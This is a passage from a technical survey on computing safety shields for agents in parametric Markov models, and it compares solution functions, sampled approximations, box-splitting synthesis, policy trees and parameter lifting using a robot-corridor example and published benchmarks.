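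A measurement in the survey by Jansen and colleagues shows how far exact formulas had come by 2022. A program took about 90 seconds to compute a solution function for a circuit of NAND gates, a basic type of logic gate, with unknown failure rates. The model had about 300,000 states and 400,000 transitions, and the function had 4,640 monomials of degree up to 200. Evaluating a few thousand monomials takes a small fraction of a second, whereas a model checker has to go through 400,000 transitions many times. A system that updates its estimates often would soon save the 90 seconds it took to compute the function.

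The other measurement concerns a Bayesian network, a graph of random variables that each depend directly on a few others. With 76 variables and 200 parameters, the solution function had about 7.5 million monomials of degree up to 16 and took about 400 seconds to compute. Evaluating it term by term can take over 100 million multiplications, so the gain over model checking is doubtful. Both measurements cover only one probability from one starting state. Brorholt and colleagues' largest model would need such a function for each of its 8,000 state-action pairs, and for every policy that might be the safest.

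### A sampled approximation

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, give up the exact function and fit a simple polynomial to sampled values. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a template, for example a quadratic polynomial in the parameters, with unknown coefficients.
2. Draw random instantiations and run an ordinary model checker on each.
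3. Choose the coefficients that make the largest error over all samples as small as possible. This error is the margin λ.

Because the model checker finds the best policy for each sample, the procedure also works for MDPs, where the exact function has kinks. The polynomial comes with a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". With confidence 1−η, it differs from the true function by at most λ everywhere except on a fraction ε of the parameter values. The number of samples has to be at least

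(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m),

where m is the number of coefficients plus one. A quadratic polynomial in two parameters has six coefficients, so ε = η = 0.05 requires 400 samples. With 200 parameters it has 20,301 coefficients, and the formula requires about 812,000 samples. That is a lot of model checking, but it is far from exponential growth.

The guarantee is too weak for a shield because it covers a random draw from the parameter space, and an environment's true probabilities are not drawn this way. If they lie in the exceptional 5%, the estimates converge to a point where the polynomial may be wrong by any amount, and the shield then repeats the same error for the rest of the run. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for every parameter value without a further verification step.

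The margin is also a problem. In their example, a cloud service with two unknown probabilities, two quadratic fits of the same function had margins of 0.034 and 0.038. With the smaller margin and a threshold of θ = 0.05, a cautious shield could allow an action only where the polynomial is at most 0.016, so it would block many actions that are safe enough. A higher-degree polynomial reduces the margin but needs more samples.

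Approximating many functions also takes more samples. One run of the model checker gives the risks of all actions in all states, so 8,000 polynomials can share the same samples. But each polynomial's error bound may fail on a different 5% of the parameter space, and together these regions could cover all of it. Dividing both ε and η by 8,000 is a simple way to make all the bounds hold at once on 95% of the space. For a quadratic template in two parameters, this raises the number of samples from 400 to about six million. Each sample takes one run of the model checker, whereas resynthesizing the shield at each of ten updates takes ten runs.

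The approximation could still serve as a filter. The shield would block an action without running the model checker if the polynomial is well above the threshold, and would run the checker before allowing any action. Errors in the approximation would then reduce the agent's freedom but not its safety, provided that the shield leaves at least one permitted action in every state.

In the same paper, Chi and colleagues search for the highest risk anywhere in a box of plausible values, which a shield needs when it looks up the whole box. They use DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", an algorithm that evaluates a function at the centres of boxes and keeps splitting the most promising ones. With a limit of ten minutes, the best variant of DIRECT solved 1,516 of 2,997 test problems, while taking the most extreme value among random samples solved 1,979. On the 1,339 problems where both standard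 DIRECT and sampling finished, DIRECT found a better optimum in 1,127. The differences were mostly small, averaging 0.0046 for probabilities, but a shield underestimates the risk if the samples miss the maximum.

DIRECT can bound the function at every point in the box if a limit L on the function's steepness is known. The true maximum then exceeds the best value found by at most L times the largest distance from a centre to a corner of its box. For Markov chains with linear transition probabilities, Chi and colleagues propose setting L to the number of states times the largest coefficient of a parameter. This value is too low for chains with loops. The corridor with separate probabilities r for the step onto the ledge and t for the return has four states, so the formula gives L = 4, but its solution function r(1−t) / (1−rt) has a slope of about 25 in r at r = t = 0.99. A shield that relied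 on this formula could allow actions above the threshold.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Better programs may improve on all these measurements, but complexity theory sets limits that hold for any program. The basic problem is feasibility, which means deciding whether any instantiation satisfies the specification. For the corridor under a fixed policy, this could mean deciding whether any value of p keeps the crash probability at or below 0.05.

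Such questions lead to the existential theory of the reals (ETR), the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers that satisfy these polynomial equations and inequalities". For example, some p between 0 and 1 satisfies p² ≤ 0.05 · (1 − p + p²). The complexity class of the same name contains every problem that a program can translate into a statement of this form in polynomial time. The class includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and is contained in PSPACE, the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

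Feasibility for a parametric Markov chain belongs to this class because it reduces to polynomial inequalities. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that feasibility is also complete for the class. This means every problem in the class reduces to it, so it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root.

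The proof turns polynomials into Markov chains. Take the question whether some v and w between 0 and 1 satisfy vw − v ≥ −0.1. Negative terms are a problem because probabilities are never negative, but adding 1 on both sides gives vw + (1−v) ≥ 0.9, and halving gives

½ · vw + ½ · (1−v) ≥ 0.45.

The left-hand side is the probability of reaching the target in a small chain that starts with a fair coin toss. After heads, the chain reaches the target if two steps in a row succeed, the first with probability v and the second with probability w. After tails, it reaches the target if a single step with probability 1−v succeeds. So the inequality has a solution exactly if, for some values of v and w, the chain reaches the target with probability at least 0.45. The chain has no loops, and its transition probabilities are all v, 1−v, w, 1−w or constants, so restricting the models to this simple form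 does not make the problem easier.

The theorem covers "at most" and "at least" bounds. For strict bounds on chains, Junges and colleagues show only that the problem is NP-hard. For MDPs, they prove completeness, even with strict bounds, for the question of whether some instantiation makes every policy meet the bound. This question arises when a shield checks an action for a whole box of plausible values. The check fails exactly when the box contains an instantiation at which every later policy exceeds θ.

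Finding the risk for a single estimate is much easier, because a model checker can do it in polynomial time once numbers replace the parameters. Resynthesis therefore avoids the hard problem, but a method that describes whole sets of parameter values in advance has to deal with it. The hardness also depends on parameters that occur in several states. If each parameter occurs in only one state, every state can take its own worst value, and region checks that avoid the formula give exact answers in polynomial time. Separate parameters therefore make the formula long but a box of parameter values easy to check, while shared parameters tend to make the formula shorter and the check harder.

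If the number of parameters is fixed in advance, say at two, feasibility for chains can be decided in polynomial time. A program can compute the solution function in polynomial time by the theorem above, and it can decide polynomial inequalities in a fixed number of unknowns in polynomial time too. For MDPs with a fixed number of parameters, Junges and colleagues show that the problem is in NP. When the question is whether some instantiation and some policy together meet the bound, this follows because guessing the policy reduces the MDP to a chain. In 2022 Jansen and colleagues still listed the exact complexity for MDPs as open. The NP result doesn't provide a way to find the policy, so a program without a better method has to try the policies one after another.

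## One policy for each part of the parameter space, from 2011

In a model with choices, each policy has its own formula for the crash probability in terms of the parameters, and the lowest crash probability is the minimum of these formulas. This minimum is a piecewise function because different policies can be safest for different parameter values.

The corridor has two pieces, p² / (1−p+p²) for always taking short and q for taking long. Short is safer above the curve q = p² / (1−p+p²), and long is safer below it. The curve passes through q = 0.011 at p = 0.1 and q = 0.077 at p = 0.25, so the estimate (0.1, 0.08) lies above it and (0.25, 0.03) lies below it.

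### How many policies compete

Each state with two actions doubles the number of policies, so k such states give 2ᵏ policies. A model with 2,000 states and four actions in each has 4²⁰⁰⁰ policies, a number with 1,205 digits.

Many of these policies are never the safest and contribute no piece. But *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) constructs models in which every policy contributes one. Each model has n states in a row, a target at the end and a failure state. In state i, one action moves on with probability xᵢ and the other with probability 1−xᵢ, and otherwise the run fails. The first action is better if xᵢ is above ½, and the second if it is below. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations of high and low parameters therefore needs its own policy, although the model has only n+2 states.

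A list of policies is an unnecessarily long description of this model. The highest probability of success is the product of the larger of xᵢ and 1−xᵢ over all states, which takes n comparisons and n−1 multiplications to compute. The construction also needs a separate parameter in every state. For a fixed number of parameters, Winkler and colleagues show that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given set of policies contains a best one for every parameter value, but they leave open whether the number of necessary policies can grow exponentially.

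Hahn and colleagues' encoding turns choices into extra parameters, but it does not avoid this growth. The program still has to try every setting of the extra parameters that remain in the final formula, and in the worst case there are as many settings as policies.

In the experiments with a file transfer protocol, the largest model had 80,142 states and 1,036 extra parameters. The analysis took about six minutes because the extra parameters disappeared when the program merged equivalent states. Without merging, none of the analyses finished within an hour. In a model where the choices matter more, the extra parameters would stay in the formula even after merging.

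The encoding also works only for the highest probability of reaching a target, whereas a shield needs the lowest probability of a crash. Suppose the robot in the corridor can also wait at the entrance. Let w be 1 if it waits and 0 if it takes short. The crash probability x then satisfies

x = w · x + (1−w) · (p² + p(1−p) · x).

Solving for x gives a fraction with the factor 1−w in both the numerator and the denominator. Cancelling it leaves p² / (1−p+p²), which doesn't depend on w. But a robot that waits forever never crashes, so the true minimum is 0. Such an error makes a shield too strict rather than unsafe, because the formula gives too high a crash probability for policies that avoid the crash altogether. The original corridor doesn't have this problem because every run ends at the goal or in a crash.

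### The corridor's shield map

With only two policies, the complete shield for θ = 0.05 fits into a few lines. It allows long if q is at most 0.05, whatever the value of p.

The condition for short has two cases. If q is 0.05 or more, switching to long after a return from the ledge cannot bring short below the threshold. The limit is then the same as for "always short", with p at most about 0.205. If q is smaller than 0.05, a robot that returns from the ledge can take long, and the condition becomes

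p² + p(1−p)q ≤ 0.05.

The largest allowed p then rises slightly as q falls, from 0.208 at q = 0.04 to 0.216 at q = 0.02, and approaches 0.224 as q goes to zero.

| Value of q | Value of p | Actions that meet the threshold | Share of all (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.05 | up to the boundary for short | short and long | 1% |
| above 0.05 | up to 0.205 | short only | 19% |
| at most 0.05 | beyond the boundary for short | long only | 4% |
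| above 0.05 | above 0.205 | neither | 76% |

All four areas meet at (0.205, 0.05), where both actions have a risk of 0.05. The first estimate, (0.1, 0.08), is in the area for short only, and the second, (0.25, 0.03), is in the area for long only.

The third estimate, (0.21, 0.01), lies in a thin strip between p = 0.205 and the slanted boundary. A shield based on "always short" would lose this strip, but the strip covers only 0.05% of the square because the corridor has a single choice. In a model with many choices, one fixed backup policy can be far from the safest in large parts of the space.

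Where neither action meets the threshold, the fallback applies, with its margin of 0.01. At p = 0.3, it allows both actions if q is between about 0.101 and 0.124, only long below that range, and only short above it. The fourth estimate, (0.3, 0.1), is just below the range. The ledge needs no map because it has only one action.

### Boxes with one safest policy each

For larger models, a program has to find the pieces by itself. In 2011, Hahn, Han and Zhang, in *Synthesis for PCTL in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, gave up the encoding and divided the parameter space into boxes. (PCTL is a logic for stating bounds on probabilities.) They look for boxes in which one policy is the best throughout. For the lowest crash probability, the method runs as follows:

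1. Test the centre. Take the largest open box, which at the start is the whole parameter space. Insert the values at its centre, and find the safest policy there with an ordinary model checker.
2. Compute the formulas. Use state elimination to get the crash probability from every state under this policy.
3. Check the policy. For each state and action, compute the crash probability if the agent takes that action once and then follows the policy. If no such deviation is safer anywhere in the box, the policy is the safest throughout the box.
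4. Compare with the threshold. If the crash probability is on the same side of the threshold everywhere in the box, label the box as accepting or rejecting.
5. Split. If step 3 or step 4 fails, cut the box in half along its longest side and return both halves to the open boxes.

The program stops when the open boxes cover less than a chosen share of the space.

Step 3 is particularly useful for a shield. If the policy is the safest one, the crash probability after a single deviation from it is the risk of the deviating action. The program therefore obtains a formula for the risk of every action in every state and can compare each formula with θ.

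In the box with p between 0.05 and 0.15 and q between 0.02 and 0.10, short is the safest choice at the centre, (0.1, 0.06). Step 3 then checks that p² / (1−p+p²) is at most q in the whole box. This fails in the corner (0.15, 0.02), where the formula gives 0.026, so the program cuts the box at p = 0.1. The left half passes, but the right half fails because of the same corner, so the program cuts it again. After four cuts, one sixteenth of the original box is still undecided.

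The shield could have allowed short without any of these cuts, because the risk of short is at most 0.026 everywhere in the box, well below the threshold. The program kept cutting because it was computing the safest policy rather than any policy that was safe enough.

The same effect appeared in Hahn and colleagues' case study of a randomised consensus protocol, in which two processes agree on a vote by moving a shared counter up or down. Process i moves it down with probability pᵢ and up otherwise. The processes vote 1 when the counter is low enough and 2 when it is high enough. The parameters are p₁ and p₂, and the policy determines which process moves next.

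The first specification required that both processes vote 2 with probability at least ¼, whatever the order of moves. Two policies divided the parameter space along the diagonal p₁ = p₂. Boxes on the diagonal stayed undecided even where the specification clearly held or failed, because the worst order of moves changed inside them. The second specification, a bound of 25 on the expected number of steps, involved eight policies, which met along four lines.

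The table gives the run times with 5% of the space left undecided. K is a constant that determines how far the counter has to move, and the bound in the first specification changes with K.

| K | States | Lowest probability | With comparison to the bound | Lowest expected steps | With comparison to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 272 | 4.7 s | 22.8 s | 288 s | 945 s |
| 3 | 400 | 13.7 s | 56.7 s | 4,610 s | over 90 min |
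| 5 | 656 | 65.5 s | 215 s | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| 7 | 912 | 273 s | 657 s | over 90 min | over 90 min |

The largest model had 3.4 times as many states as the smallest, and computing the lowest probability took 58 times as long. If an ordinary check of the largest model takes a tenth of a second, an agent has to update its estimate more than 6,500 times to make up the 657 seconds. Hahn and colleagues called their program preliminary and expected a more advanced one to be faster.

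The results are also not guaranteed to be correct. Steps 3 and 4 have to show that an inequality holds at every point of a box, and the proof that the method is correct assumes this check is exact. Exact solvers did not finish a single box within several minutes, so Hahn and colleagues tested only the corners and some random points inside. They warn against using this approximate check where the answer is critical, as it is for a shield.

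The 2011 paper also describes earlier work by Fribourg and André that goes in the opposite direction, starting from one instantiation, finding the best policy there, and then computing the set of parameter values for which this policy stays the best. A learning agent could use this method on demand and compute policies only for the parts of the parameter space that its estimates reach.

### PRISM's list of boxes

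The parametric mode of PRISM uses the same approach for MDPs. The user names the parameters and gives a range for each, and the program returns a list of boxes. Each box comes with a formula if the question is about a probability, or with true or false if it is about a bound. The manual's sample output has a single box, with x from 0 to 1 and the formula (2x−5) / (8x−12). For the lowest crash probability in the corridor, the list would contain boxes with p² / (1−p+p²) above the curve and boxes with q below it.

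By default, PRISM may leave up to 5% of the parameter space undecided. In the corridor, meeting this limit takes a grid of about 32 by 64 boxes. A rising curve from one corner of the square to the opposite corner crosses at most 95 of them, or 4.6% of the area. Reducing the undecided share by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many boxes along the curve. The number of boxes grows faster with more parameters. With five, halving the undecided share takes about 16 times as many boxes along the border.

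A shield can avoid most of this work. Any policy's formula gives an upper bound on the lowest risk, so in an undecided box the program can evaluate the formulas from both sides and take the smaller value. If only a few policies matter, it can skip the boxes and evaluate every formula at each new estimate. A missing policy would make the shield stricter than necessary but would not make it allow an action whose risk is above the threshold.

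This also matters because PRISM's check of a box is approximate. The formulas are exact, but the program decides whether one applies to a whole box by testing its edges and, by default, five random points. For example, in the die made from two coins, if q = 0.5 and p lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the probability of the face is below 0.171 at both ends but above it in 28% of the range. Five random points all miss that part about 19% of the time, and the program would then wrongly report that the probability never exceeds 0.171.

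For MDPs, PRISM's parametric mode can compute expected rewards and the probability of ever reaching a state, but it doesn't support limits on the number of steps. The shield by Brorholt and colleagues uses risks calculated over the next 100 steps. To compute those risks in PRISM, an engineer would have to add a step counter to the model, which could make it about 100 times larger.

### Searching for a policy that suits the whole range

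If one policy were the safest for all parameter values, there would be no need to divide the parameter space. Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova (2017), in *SEA-PARAM*, call such a policy dominant. They consider an agent that cannot measure the parameters and so must choose one policy for the whole range. Their program lists every policy that depends only on the current state, uses PRISM to compute a formula for each, and uses the algebra program Mathematica to compare the formulas.

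A dominant policy need not exist. The corridor has none, because short is the safest choice above the curve and long is the safest below it. Arming and colleagues therefore define other ways to rank policies. An "optimistic" policy has the highest success probability at its most favourable parameter values, and a "pessimistic" policy has the best worst case. An "expectation" policy has the best average over the parameter space, and a "stable" policy is the one whose success probability varies the least. The pessimistic policy would suit a shield, which has to hold for unfavourable values too.

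They tested the program on a robot in a small grid. The robot tries to move north, south, east or west but sometimes ends up to the left or right of its position instead. Some cells are holes that it cannot leave. They plotted two 3-by-3 grids with one parameter, and no policy was dominant in either. In one of them, every policy had a worst-case success probability of 0, so all the policies tied in the pessimistic ranking.

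The largest test was a 4-by-4 grid with one hole and one parameter. Fourteen cells offered a choice: three corners with two moves each, seven cells on the edge with three, and four inner cells with four. This gives

2³ · 3⁷ · 4⁴ = 4,478,976 policies.

The policies had 2,010,270 different formulas between them. Computing the formulas took about 25 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores, and finding the optimistic policy took another 12 hours. A similar 5-by-5 grid would have 82,944 times as many policies. Even if each formula took no longer to compute, computing them all would take more than 230 years. Arming and colleagues see the analysis as work to be done before the system runs, and concede that it may work only on small examples.

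In *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018) look directly for a single policy that is best on average, instead of a list of policies. They assume a known probability distribution over the parameter values, which turns the problem into a partially observable MDP, a model in which the agent cannot see the full state. Here the agent cannot see the parameter value. A policy that is good on average can still be dangerous for some parameter values, so a good average is weak protection for a shield.

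### Policy trees

Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024), in *Policies Grow on Trees*, accept any policy that meets the threshold, not only the safest one. They replace the continuous parameter space with a finite family of MDPs that have the same states and actions. In their example, a robot carrying coffee has to reach a desk with a probability of at least 99%. Each position of a chair in the room gives one MDP.

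The result is a tree that repeatedly divides the family into smaller groups. Each leaf contains either one policy that works for all MDPs in its group or the statement that no MDP in the group has a working policy. If the chair is on the right, the robot goes along the left wall. If it is in the upper left part of the room, the robot goes through the lower right corner. If it is too close to the entrance, no policy reaches 99%.

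To find a policy for a group, the program solves a game. At each step, one player picks the robot's action, and then an opponent picks the MDP that determines the action's effect. The opponent may pick a different MDP each time. If the first player can still reach the threshold, the resulting policy works for every MDP in the group. If not, the program lets a single player pick both the actions and the MDPs. If this player also misses the threshold, no MDP in the group has a working policy. Otherwise, the program splits the group and repeats the process on each part. Parameter lifting, a method for whole regions of continuous parameters, builds on a similar game.

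In the corridor, accepting any safe policy removes the curved border. Let p and q each range from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, which gives 9,801 MDPs. With the right splits, a tree for θ = 0.05 has three leaves: the long policy if q is at most 0.05, the short policy if q is above 0.05 and p is at most 0.20, and no safe policy in the remaining cases. The method by Hahn and colleagues would need many small boxes to follow the curve where the safest policy changes, even though both policies are safe enough on the part of the curve below the threshold.

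The experiments show how much the result depends on the model. The program merges leaves with compatible policies before it reports the number of policies. The last column gives the program's speed relative to solving the MDPs one by one. For the first three models, Andriushchenko and colleagues extrapolated the one-by-one time.

| Model | MDPs in the family | Policies | Time | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
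| dodge-3 | 94 million | 246 | 1,453 s | 1,129 |
| rov-100 | about 20 million | 69 | 728 s | 52 |
| uav-work | about 2 million | 6 | 118 s | 86 |
| virus | about 70,000 | 515 | 413 s | 0.7 |
| rocks-6-4 | 6,561 | 2,238 | 108 s | 0.2 |

In the last model, the robot has to deliver coffee to four desks in unknown places. One policy works for the whole family, since the robot can visit every cell. Solving the game does not find this policy because the opponent keeps moving a desk away from the robot. The program had to split the family until every MDP had its own leaf, and merging still left more than 2,000 policies.

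Even in the best result in the table, the tree saves no time for an agent that makes few updates. The extrapolated time for dodge-3 is about 0.017 seconds per MDP, so an agent would have to look up more than 80,000 estimates before the 1,453 seconds of preparation saved any time. The tree is useful for a manufacturer that has to cover millions of rooms in advance.

A policy tree is also not yet a shield, because each leaf gives only one safe policy, while a shield lists every action that is safe enough. At (0.1, 0.03), the corridor's tree gives only long, although the threshold also allows short. Building a separate tree for each state-action pair would find all the allowed actions, but a model with thousands of pairs would need thousands of trees. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered computing all working policies for each MDP, which would be closer to a shield, but this took too much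 computation in preliminary tests.

A family also differs from a continuous parameter. Showing that a policy works at p = 0.20 and p = 0.21 does not prove that it is safe at 0.205. But a family can contain MDPs with different graphs, such as rooms with the chair in different places, while the methods for parametric MDPs require the graph to stay the same.

### One policy for each value or one for all

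The corridor's map shows whether each parameter value has a safe policy, but that policy may differ from one value to the next. A leaf of a policy tree gives a stronger guarantee, that a single policy is safe for all values in its group.

No action is safe at both (p, q) = (0.1, 0.2) and (p, q) = (0.4, 0.01). At the first point, short has a risk of 0.011 and long a risk of 0.2, so only short is safe. At the second, short has a risk of 0.162 and long a risk of 0.01, so only long is safe.

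This causes no difficulty if the robot knows the true value. But if it knows only that the corridor is either dry and crowded (the first value) or wet and empty (the second), it has to act before it finds out which, so it needs one policy that is safe in both cases. When the true value is unknown, a shield needs this stronger guarantee for all values that are still plausible.

Checking each action separately is not enough, because an action's risk is calculated assuming the safest policy afterwards, and that policy may depend on the unknown value. Suppose there is a door in front of the corridor, and the action "enter" takes the robot to the entrance s. The risk of entering is 0.011 in the dry corridor and 0.01 in the wet one, so a shield that looks up the two values one at a time would let the robot in. Once inside, the robot has no action that is safe in both cases. Taking short first and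 switching to long after a slip doesn't help, since in the wet corridor the robot would still crash with probability 0.162.

In the original corridor, this difference doesn't appear over a complete box of values, because the highest p and the highest q together are the worst case for both policies. A policy that is safe in that corner is safe in the whole box. In other models, a parameter can help one policy and hurt another. Arming and colleagues give an example with two policies that succeed with probabilities p and 1−p. For every p, one of them succeeds at least half the time, but each almost always fails at one end of the range.

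Their example also shows that a policy with memory can do better than one without. Before the choice, the agent sees the outcome of one random step with the same unknown p. If it picks its action according to that outcome, it succeeds with probability p² + (1−p)², which is never below ½. Its average over all p is ⅔, compared with ½ for each of the two policies without memory. At p = 0.1, however, it succeeds only 82% of the time, while an agent that knew p would succeed 90% of the time.

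Finding one policy for all values is also harder. For a finite family of MDPs, finding a working policy for each takes time proportional to the number of MDPs, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that deciding whether a single memoryless policy works for all of them is NP-complete. Winkler and colleagues prove that this problem is also NP-complete for parametric MDPs with strict bounds and a fixed number of parameters, and it remains NP-hard with one parameter and no loops. Policies with memory can do better, but searching for them is closely related to solving partially observable MDPs, which takes even more computation.

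The divisions into boxes and leaves can still help. If all plausible values lie in one accepting box of the 2011 method that an exact check has confirmed, the box's policy is safe for all of them. The same holds for a leaf of a policy tree if its group contains all the plausible values. If the values are spread over several boxes or leaves, the program has to test whether one of the policies is safe for all of them, or build the shield for that set of values directly.

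## Checking whole regions without a formula, from 2015

An action is safe throughout a box of parameter values if its risk never exceeds θ there, and a program can prove this without computing the exact risk at every point. Hahn and colleagues' 2011 program could not prove it, because it tested only the corners of a box and some random points. Methods developed since 2015 can, and the most widely used of them does so without computing a formula.

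### Sampling, guessing and proving

In 2015 Dehnert, Junges and colleagues presented PROPhESY, a tool that divides the parameter space into accepting and rejecting boxes. As Junges and colleagues describe a later version, it repeats three steps:

1. Sample. Insert some parameter values and run an ordinary model checker on each. If a box contains both a value that meets the specification and one that does not, the tool can split it without any further check.
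2. Guess a box. Pick a box whose samples all agree, and guess that the rest of the box agrees with them.
3. Prove or refute the guess. A solver searches the box for a value that contradicts the guess. If no such value exists, the box gets its label. If the solver finds one, it becomes a new sample and the tool tries a smaller box.

Large boxes cover the space quickly, but the guess fails more often for them. One strategy grows a box from a corner of the space until it reaches a sample of the other kind. This does not work for the die made from two coins, where the values at which the face comes up at least 15% of the time include no corner of the square. The tool therefore also needs a way to split boxes in the middle.

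The solver in step 3 decides whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. For models with choices, Junges and colleagues give it one inequality per action. Take the corridor and the action short, with p between 0.05 and 0.15 and q between 0.02 and 0.10. Let x and y be unknowns for the entrance and the ledge. The solver looks for values in the box that satisfy

x ≤ q, x ≤ p · y, y ≤ p + (1−p) · x, and p · y > 0.05.

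The two limits on x, one for each action, keep x at or below the crash probability of the safest policy. The last inequality requires short to be too risky even then. No values satisfy all four constraints, so the shield can allow short in the whole box. The 2011 method kept cutting this box because the safest policy changes inside it, but the solver does not have to identify the safest policy.

The drawback is that every state adds an unknown. The inequalities multiply these unknowns by the parameters, so a solver soon takes too long. For a Markov chain, the program can insert the solution function and keep only the parameters as unknowns, but it has to compute that function first.

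### Parameter lifting

Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016), in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever*, replaced the solver with an ordinary model checker. Their method, parameter lifting, builds on an observation that others had made about continuous-time models in biochemistry. It bounds the probability of reaching a target over a whole box in two steps:

1. Separate the states. Give each state its own copy of every parameter that occurs there, with the same lower and upper bounds.
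2. Keep only the bounds. Replace each copy by a choice between its lower and its upper bound.

The result is a parameter-free MDP whose "actions" are the bounds. A model checker can compute its highest and lowest probability of reaching the target.

The example has two parameters, x between 0.1 and 0.8 and y between 0.4 and 0.7. From its initial state, the chain moves to state A with probability x and to state B otherwise. From A it reaches the target with probability 1−y and moves to B with probability y. From B it moves to A with probability y and otherwise gets stuck. Lowering y therefore raises the probability of reaching the target from A but reduces it from B.

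In the lifted model, each state picks the bound that suits it. The start picks x = 0.8, A picks y = 0.4 and B picks y = 0.7. The probability of reaching the target is then 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 · 0.7), or about 0.833, from A, and 0.7 times that, or about 0.583, from B. From the start it is

0.8 · 0.833 + 0.2 · 0.583 = 47/60, or about 0.783.

No single value of y produces this. With the same y in both places, the probability is (x + (1−x)y) / (1+y). Its maximum is 22/35, or about 0.629, at x = 0.8 and y = 0.4. The lower bound has the same weakness, since lifting gives 0.192 while the true minimum is 0.329.

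Checking the two bounds of each copy is enough because each copy occurs in only one state. If all other copies stay fixed, the probability is a quotient of two linear functions of that copy, and such a quotient never peaks inside an interval where its denominator is not zero. The die's probability could peak inside the range of p only because p occurred in two states.

The lifted chains include every chain that the original box allows, so the upper bound can be too high but never too low. The method is therefore sound, meaning that if it labels a box as accepting or rejecting, the label is correct for every value in the box. An inconclusive answer can mean that the box contains both accepting and rejecting values, or only that the bound was too loose.

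Junges and colleagues state the conditions for this guarantee. The region must be graph-preserving, and it must be a box that includes its edges, so that each parameter has fixed bounds and the highest probability occurs somewhere in the box. The model must also be locally monotone, which roughly means that no parameter appears with a power above 1 in a transition probability. For example, p, 1−p and pq are allowed, but p(1−p) is not.

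The guarantee also assumes exact calculation. Quatmann and colleagues solved the lifted models by repeated insertion, as in the corridor's first calculation, to a precision of one millionth, and they warn that numerical instability can be a problem. A shield based on the result should therefore leave a small margin below θ or use a solution method that bounds its error.

### Splitting the box

The error comes from states that pick different values for the same parameter. In a smaller box they cannot differ as much. In the example, cutting the range of y into equal strips and taking the highest bound among them gives these figures:

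| Strips | Upper bound | Excess over the true maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.663 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.645 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.637 | 0.008 |

Each halving of the strips roughly halves the error. Cutting the range of x would not help, because x occurs in only one state.

A program can cut some strips more finely than others. To prove that the probability is at most 0.65, it checks the whole box, then two halves, then four quarters. Three of the quarters pass. The program cuts the fourth, next to y = 0.4, in half, and both halves pass, so nine checks are enough.

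### Choices and intervals

In a parametric MDP, the agent chooses actions in addition to the choice of bounds, so the lifted model is a two-player game. In the corridor, the robot first picks short or long. An opponent then picks the lower or upper bound of p or q, and picks again if the robot reaches the ledge. For an upper bound on the risk, the robot minimises the crash probability and the opponent maximises it. If the result is at most θ, the box is accepting. In the check for a rejecting box, both players minimise the crash probability, so one player can make all the choices and the game is again an MDP.

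The game adds a second source of error because solving it means finding one policy that works for the whole box, although a shield needs such a policy anyway when the true value is unknown. Junges and colleagues show that both errors vanish as the boxes shrink.

Lifted models are closely related to interval Markov chains, in which each transition probability is given only by bounds. In the example, state A reaches the target with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 and otherwise moves to B. An interval Markov chain also allows the values between these bounds, but the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the target occur at the ends, so both models give the same results. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the whole method this way, replacing each transition probability with the interval of values it takes in the box.

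The two versions can differ if a state has more than two successors. Suppose a state has three, with probabilities p/2, p/2 and 1−p, and p lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The intervals allow the combination 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which no value of p produces. The 2016 version excludes this combination because it keeps p the same within a state.

### Covering the parameter space

To cover the whole parameter space, the program uses much the same loop as the 2011 method, but it labels boxes by lifting and splits those that lifting cannot label. It stops once the labelled boxes cover, say, 95% of the space. An engineer can stop it earlier, because the labels found so far stay valid.

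The number of boxes the program has to check depends heavily on how it splits them. For the action short in the corridor with θ = 0.05, the border between accepting and rejecting values is almost a straight line, with p between 0.205 and 0.224. Cutting every undecided box into quarters takes 125 checks before the undecided part falls below 5%, while cutting only the range of p takes 15. This is why PROPhESY uses samples to decide where to cut.

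Quatmann and colleagues tested the loop on 24 cases, limiting each to one hour and 30 gigabytes of memory. They let every parameter range from 0.00001 to 0.99999 and aimed for 95% coverage. The table gives the faster of two runs, with and without merging equivalent states first. The vehicle is semi-autonomous and is modelled as an MDP.

| Model | Parameters | States | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
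| Crowds | 2 | 8,364,409 | 116 | 518 s |
| Crowds, larger | 2 | 45,421,597 | 119 | 2,935 s |
| NAND circuit | 2 | 865,592 | 360 | 735 s |
| Vehicle, large | 2 | 1,307,395 | 37 | 1,612 s |
| Vehicle, small | 2 | 379 | 162 | under 1 s |
| Vehicle, small | 4 | 379 | 621,175 | 917 s |

Lifting finished 21 of the 24 cases. Quatmann and colleagues tried 30 configurations of PRISM, which uses the 2011 method, but it produced a correct result within the hour on only two cases. On eight cases, its fastest configuration gave a wrong answer. For the smallest consensus protocol, with 272 states, lifting took less than a second and PRISM took 31 seconds. Quatmann and colleagues also tried checking boxes with a solver, as PROPhESY did at first. This did not reach 95% on any of the models they tried, but they used a simple rule for choosing boxes, and the solver often got stuck on a few boxes.

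The largest Crowds model finished only because merging reduced it to 120 states. Merging also reduces the smaller model to 120 states, but lifting handled all 8.4 million of its original states in 1,880 seconds without merging. For the NAND circuit, merging removed only about a fifth of the states and made the run almost three times as long.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which limits the method. With two more parameters and the same number of states, the small vehicle needed almost 4,000 times as many boxes, though the time per box hardly changed.

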